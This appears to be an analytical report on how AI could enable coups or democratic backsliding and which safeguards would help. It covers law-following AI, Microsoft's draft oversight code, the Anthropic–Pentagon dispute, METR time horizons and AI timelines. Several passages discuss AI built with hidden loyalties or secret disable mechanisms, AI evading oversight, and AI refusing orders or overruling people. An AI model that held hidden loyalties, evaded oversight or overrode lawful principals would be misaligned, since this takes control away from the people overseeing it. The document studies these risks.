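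A leader has good reasons not to trust AI with a seizure of power, and a cautious one might prefer generals he has paid for years. An AI system could misread a confusing situation, or it might secretly serve someone else. Forethought worries that the head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the military later buys. In 2025 it judged that such deception was still basic and easy to detect, but expected detection to become harder.

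Leaders are not always cautious, however. Von Knebel argues that AI could give an advantage to those most willing to use it carelessly. A president who expects to go to prison after leaving office may accept a high risk of failure. AI's unreliability also does little to protect the public, since a failed coup can still kill people. It does make an early AI-enabled coup less likely to succeed, but that will matter less if the technology becomes more dependable.

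Automated forces would still need people to repair machines, run data centres and give commands. These people could refuse too, but there would be fewer of them, so a leader could choose them more carefully. Yoon needed many people he had not chosen. In the example with two human units left, cutting each unit's probability of refusal from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the leader's chance of success from 64 to 90 percent.

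Technicians' refusals would also take longer to have an effect. A battalion that refuses an order is useless at once, but a machine can usually keep working for a while after its mechanics walk out. The Korean legislators had to vote within a few hours, and a strike by engineers would do little in that time, though it could make it much harder for a regime to stay in power for years.

Large numbers of people are a safeguard partly because they differ from one another, and buying AI from several companies would restore some of that independence. Suppose the eight automated units all run copies of one model, which is as likely to refuse the order as a human unit is, but every copy makes the same decision. The chance that all ten units comply is then 0.8 for the model times 0.64 for the two human units, or 51 percent, compared with 11 percent for ten human units. If four suppliers each provide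 the AI for two units, and their models decide independently, the chance falls to 26 percent.

In practice, copies of the same model might respond differently if they received different information, and different companies' models might share the same weaknesses. Forethought recommends that militaries use several suppliers, but warns that this achieves little if all of them build their products with one company's AI. Competition can also help the leader, because a government that dislikes one company's restrictions can buy from a rival with fewer, unless every supplier has to meet the same rules.

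### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building "law-following AI", agents that refuse illegal orders, rather than keeping AI out of government. Such an agent would be loyal to the people it works for, but only within the law, and would follow a broad set of rules that includes core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They call agents that are loyal without this limit "AI henchmen". Under their proposal, the law would impose duties directly on AI agents and bar them from sensitive government jobs unless they had been shown to obey the law rigorously.

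Older plans for law-abiding computers required programmers to translate each rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary because language models can read statutes and court rulings and reason about them with some reliability. But a model that knows the law may still break it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that governments verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them any power.

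O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that banning government use of AI agents would be wise, though they don't rule it out. Agents could improve public services, and officials may need trustworthy AI to supervise other AI that is too complex for people to check unaided. A government without agents might also fall behind foreign rivals.

The idea of law-following AI is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus. Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines two of the idea's foundations: whether an AI agent can have legal duties without being a legal person, and whether developers have the technical means to make it comply.

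Law-following AI would work best when an order openly breaks a clear rule. Once South Korea's Assembly had voted to end martial law, an AI agent that knew about the vote would have had a clear reason to refuse further orders against the legislators. Before the vote, it would have had the harder task of judging whether there was a genuine emergency.

Gradual backsliding is a much harder case because the incumbent changes the law first. An AI agent that followed Hungarian law as written would probably have identified the marchers at Budapest Pride in 2025, while a human police officer could have chosen not to.

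It may also be unclear which institution decides what the law is. Forethought asks what AI should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal. Poland has this problem, with two rival leaderships of its Constitutional Tribunal. In Venezuela, an AI agent that accepted the Supreme Court's ruling for Maduro as final would have treated supporters of the election's real winner as lawbreakers.

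Refusals by AI could also obstruct a recovery. A system trained to respect statutes in force might have refused to carry out the Polish culture minister's 2023 order to dismiss the heads of state television. A new government could retrain or replace such a system more easily than it could remove a judge with a nine-year term, but a later government that wanted obedient AI could do the same.

### Microsoft's draft code and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

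AI companies also worry about the reverse problem, that their systems will stop obeying people. In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The 37-page document aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It applies to the company's own models (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026).

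Under Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct, models must not try to evade human oversight or carry out offensive cyber operations. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide its models from 2027. Models must also accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

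Human control is a good safeguard against AI with dangerous goals of its own, but it leaves open which humans should have that control. In December 2022 Bolsonaro was still the lawful president and commander-in-chief, so AI that always obeyed authorised people would have obeyed him. But if AI could overrule those people, it might one day overrule a president who was acting lawfully.

A model can refuse an illegal order without resisting human control and still let people shut it down, which removes part of this conflict. Baptista similarly rejected the draft decree but did not try to remove Bolsonaro. Microsoft's draft requires models to fail rather than break the rules, which would fit this kind of passive refusal if the rules covered unlawful orders from the government.

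Making a model's refusal last is harder than getting it to refuse. Even commanders Bolsonaro had appointed would not obey him, but a leader who controlled a model's training could keep changing the model until it complied, then install the new version everywhere at once. To prevent this, someone outside the leader's control has to decide how the model behaves.

At present that is often a private company, and the American government has objected to a company having that role. Anthropic, which develops Claude, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks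 the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

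The government's concern is serious, because an army that relies on a supplier's model may be unable to fight if the supplier changes or withdraws it, and nobody elected the company's executives. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to misuse advanced AI to seize power. But a supplier that gives up all influence over its model can no longer act as a check on the government that uses it. Although the dispute was about the terms of military use, not a coup, the same choice would arise if an incumbent wanted AI to carry out orders that soldiers might refuse.

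A law could require every supplier's AI models to refuse certain orders, so that neither company executives nor generals decide which ones. Legislators would have to pass it before an incumbent controlled parliament, and courts would have to remain independent enough to enforce it.

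## Whether AI would arrive faster than voters and courts can react

Legislators would ideally decide how military AI should behave before it exists. Whether they have time depends on how fast governments can adopt AI as it improves and how fast voters and courts can respond.

### Thirteen doublings in a term of office

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

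If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 13 times in a four-year term and end up roughly 10,000 times longer. The table applies the same rate to the recoveries in South Korea, Brazil, Poland and Hungary.

| Episode | Time taken | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, martial law declared to lifted | 6 hours | 0 |
| South Korea, martial law to Yoon's removal | 4 months | 1 |
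| Brazil, Bolsonaro's time in office | 4 years | 13 |
| Poland, PiS in government | 8 years | 27 |
| Poland, repair of the courts | 3 years, unfinished | 10 |
| Hungary, Fidesz in government | 16 years | 53 |
| Hungary, repair | 7 months, unfinished | 2 |

Martial law in Seoul lasted about six hours, so only AI that the military already had could have made a difference. Progress in AI matters more when backsliding is slow, because a government could replace its systems many times between elections. It also makes unfinished repairs to democratic institutions more dangerous. If PiS or a similar party won Poland's 2027 election, it would take office with the courts still in dispute and AI far better than when PiS left power.

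The factor of 10,000 is not a forecast, though. Multiplying 27 hours by 10,000 gives a task that would take one person well over a century of full-time work, and nobody could test a model on that. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. This suggests the estimate of the past trend is sound, but a doubling time 10 percent longer or shorter would change the four-year factor to about 4,500 or 29,000.

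### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why a long time horizon does not mean that AI can do whole jobs. The horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to them, and these people are slower than experienced staff. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and are not scored automatically.

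Government work is at the messy end of this range because, unlike with a computer program, no test can establish whether an official has handled a strike well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

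Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Thirteen future doublings could be harder than the same number of past ones.

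Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a general score of AI capability and used little or no data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies. But if AI companies get so much less from their models than the benchmark suggests, a ministry with old databases and few engineers will probably get even less.

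### How quickly governments adopt AI

There is much less evidence about how governments adopt AI than about AI itself. A police force or ministry has to fund and buy the system, connect it to other offices' records, and decide how much to rely on it.

Governments can buy a product quickly when it already exists, as Chinese local governments did with facial recognition soon after unrest. Connecting systems takes longer. China's Golden Shield network had run for about five years before the first pilot counties completed their street cameras.

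Caution slows AI adoption only in governments that care about mistakes, so an incumbent who tolerates errors does not have to wait for a reliable model. Amsterdam shut down its biased welfare fraud system, but errors did not stop the authorities in Xinjiang from using AI.

AI surveillance has spread well ahead of the AI systems that worry forecasters, and many governments adopted it years before today's language models existed. The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites an index by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, which found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries by 2019. Sixty-four countries used facial recognition and 52 used "smart policing". These figures don't measure how widely each country used the technology or how well it worked. Replacing officials with AI would take longer because governments would have to reorganise the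 offices where those officials work.

### Could elections continue but stop mattering?

In *Extreme power concentration*, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar argues that very fast AI progress could leave elections with little influence even if nobody cancels them. A small group with the best AI might make the most important decisions before the next election. A government would also have less reason to keep its citizens productive and content if taxes on AI companies paid for most public spending.

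Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that checks and balances had "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds". She described a future United States in which party insiders use biased AI to help choose candidates, and the candidates compete to offer the most generous state handouts while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The opposition could still win an election, but winning would change little.

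Hadshar thinks people will need AI to keep up with events, and she worries more about journalists and Supreme Court judges relying on slanted systems than about the general public doing so. A failure of this kind would be harder to notice than Venezuela's, where the loser of an election kept power by force.

Her argument depends on AI continuing to improve. She told Qureshi that if progress stopped at the level of late 2025, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. She also lists reasons why power might stay dispersed: the best AI may not pull far ahead of the rest, existing regulation may be adequate, and most people who hold power today would lose out if it became concentrated.

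The speed argument is strongest where courts must review cases one at a time. Suppose AI lets a tax authority open 2,000 politically motivated audits a month, while the courts can review only 100. After a year, 22,800 of the 24,000 victims would still be waiting for review. But an independent court could stop every audit by ruling the whole programme unlawful, if the tax authority obeyed. Courts can also react quickly if the law gives them an emergency remedy. Brazil's electoral court stopped the 2022 roadblocks within hours, whereas Glukhin's case against Russia took about four years.

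Voters cannot speed up in the same way because most elections have fixed dates. The danger is that an incumbent makes changes in one term that the next government cannot undo. PiS did this through judicial appointments, without AI. AI would make it easier if it let an incumbent replace thousands of officials in one term instead of three.

People who expect slow adoption think elections will keep up with AI. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the belief that superintelligence would transform the world soon after it arrived, and notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. If AI spread through government at that pace, voters would have several chances to remove an incumbent who misused it. But average adoption may be the wrong measure, since an incumbent who wants to stay in power needs AI in only a few places, such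 as the police and the tax office.

### Forecasters disagree by more than a decade

Forecasts of when AI will match human experts shifted sharply in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given even odds that AI able to replace the research staff would arrive before 2029.

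In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and worries that some people are overreacting. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) treats METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

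In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. They disagree mainly over whether AI can keep improving itself quickly with a fixed supply of computing power. For 2027, Erdil expects robots that can do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Clearing a parliament building would require far more capable robots.

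These forecasts have very different implications for elections. If AI could do all white-collar work before 2028, it would exist early in Lula's new term and before Hungary's next parliamentary election, due in 2030. If full automation came in 2040, Poland would hold four more parliamentary elections first, and Hungary three, assuming every term ran its full length. A forecast that can move by a year or more in three months is a poor basis for deciding either that safeguards can wait or that it is already too late. All of these forecasts are also about what AI will be able to do, not when a government will use it.

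### An index of 27 countries

A pilot index released in 2026 scores 27 countries on how well their institutions could withstand AI-amplified backsliding, but it does not measure speed. It combines scores for economic inequality, the information environment, elites, state capacity and polarization. Denmark scored highest at 86.2 and China lowest at 28.6, and the top ten were all liberal democracies.

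That result partly follows from how the index is built. It uses 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 general measures of democratic health, which its developers included so that authoritarian states would score worse than democracies with the same level of AI. A high score therefore mainly shows that a country is a healthy democracy now. A country's score also omits any indicator that lacks data, so a government that reveals little about its surveillance could look safer than it is.

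The ranking also depends on how the five scores are combined. The developers use an ordinary average, which lets a strong score make up for a weak one. A geometric average, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, penalises low scores more heavily. For example, if one country scores 90 on four measures and 20 on the fifth, and another scores 75 on all five, the first ranks higher on the ordinary average (76 to 75) but lower on the geometric average (about 67 to 75). New Zealand, whose polarization score is relatively weak, falls from 10th place to 19th when the developers switch to the geometric average. Most of their other choices had little effect on the ranking.

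Past recoveries don't show which average is better. Panzano and Tomini found no condition that every surviving democracy met, which suggests that one strength can replace another. But in Venezuela, excellent proof of an election victory did not make up for the army's loyalty to the loser.

The index also counts divided elites as a weakness, but such divisions helped remove incumbents when Magyar broke with Fidesz and when members of Yoon's own party voted against him. The index's developers recognise that it doesn't yet cover AI inside the executive branch, the risk that most concerns Forethought. It is a useful first attempt at comparing countries, but it cannot show which of them would have time to react.

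### Safeguards and who could repeal them

Most proposed safeguards protect only one or two of the conditions that recoveries have depended on. Hadshar warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that became inconvenient. The table shows how an incumbent with a parliamentary majority could do this.

| Safeguard | Conditions it mainly protects | How a majority could undo it |
|---|---|---|
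| Limits on government use of AI | Protest, elite defection | Repeal the law |
| Outside audits of AI systems | Elite defection, independent media | End the auditors' access or replace them |
| AI access for legislatures and courts | Courts, winnable elections | Cut the budget or take control of the body that has access |
| Several independent suppliers | Elite defection, independent media | Buy from one supplier, often without a new law |

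**Limits on government use** could ban facial recognition at demonstrations, or require a human officer to approve every arrest, which would preserve the officer's chance to refuse. An ordinary majority can repeal an ordinary law in days, and in 2025 Hungary's parliament quickly gave police new powers to identify marchers. A limit lasts longer if it keeps the government from building the system. Repeal takes effect at once if the network already exists, but an incumbent who repeals a ban on linking street cameras to identity records still has to link them, which could take months or years and give courts and voters time to respond.

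Outside audits could protect elites' ability to defect by revealing that a military system obeys one person, and protect independent media by revealing that a popular assistant slants its political answers. A majority can put a loyalist in charge of the audit office, but it cannot withdraw findings that auditors have already published. Hadshar adds that an audit that removed every hidden loyalty would also remove a check on government, because a well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to disable its AI if a government tried to seize power with it. Government oversight of AI companies likewise makes a coup by a company harder but abuse by the government easier.

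**Giving legislatures and courts access to AI** would help them keep up with an executive that uses it. Hadshar proposes sharing the most capable systems with trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors when releasing them widely would be unsafe. Judges could then work through a surge of cases, and opposition members could examine a complicated bill before the vote. Each party group should have its own access, because an incumbent with a majority would control any access given to parliament's leadership. Venezuela's Supreme Court already served Maduro in 2024, so better AI would only have helped it do so faster.

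**Several independent suppliers** would make it less likely that every automated unit obeyed the same unlawful order, and would give citizens a choice of assistants. An executive could weaken this safeguard more easily than any other, because purchasing decisions seldom need a vote in parliament. The American government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk without passing a new law. Hadshar also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that more countries could run advanced AI. No single parliament could repeal that arrangement, but host governments could put pressure on countries that depended on their data centres.

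Writing safeguards into a constitution would protect them from some incumbents. A constitutional limit on AI surveillance would have survived PiS's eight years in power, at least on paper, but Fidesz had the votes to remove it. Yoon lacked the votes to change the constitution and defied it.

A constitutional rule would also bind the next government. If it named particular technologies, it might be out of date within one term at the present rate of progress, and a coalition like Tusk's would not have the votes to amend it. A rule that protected a human decision, such as a judge's approval before a long detention, would stay useful longer because it would apply no matter which system identified the person to be detained.
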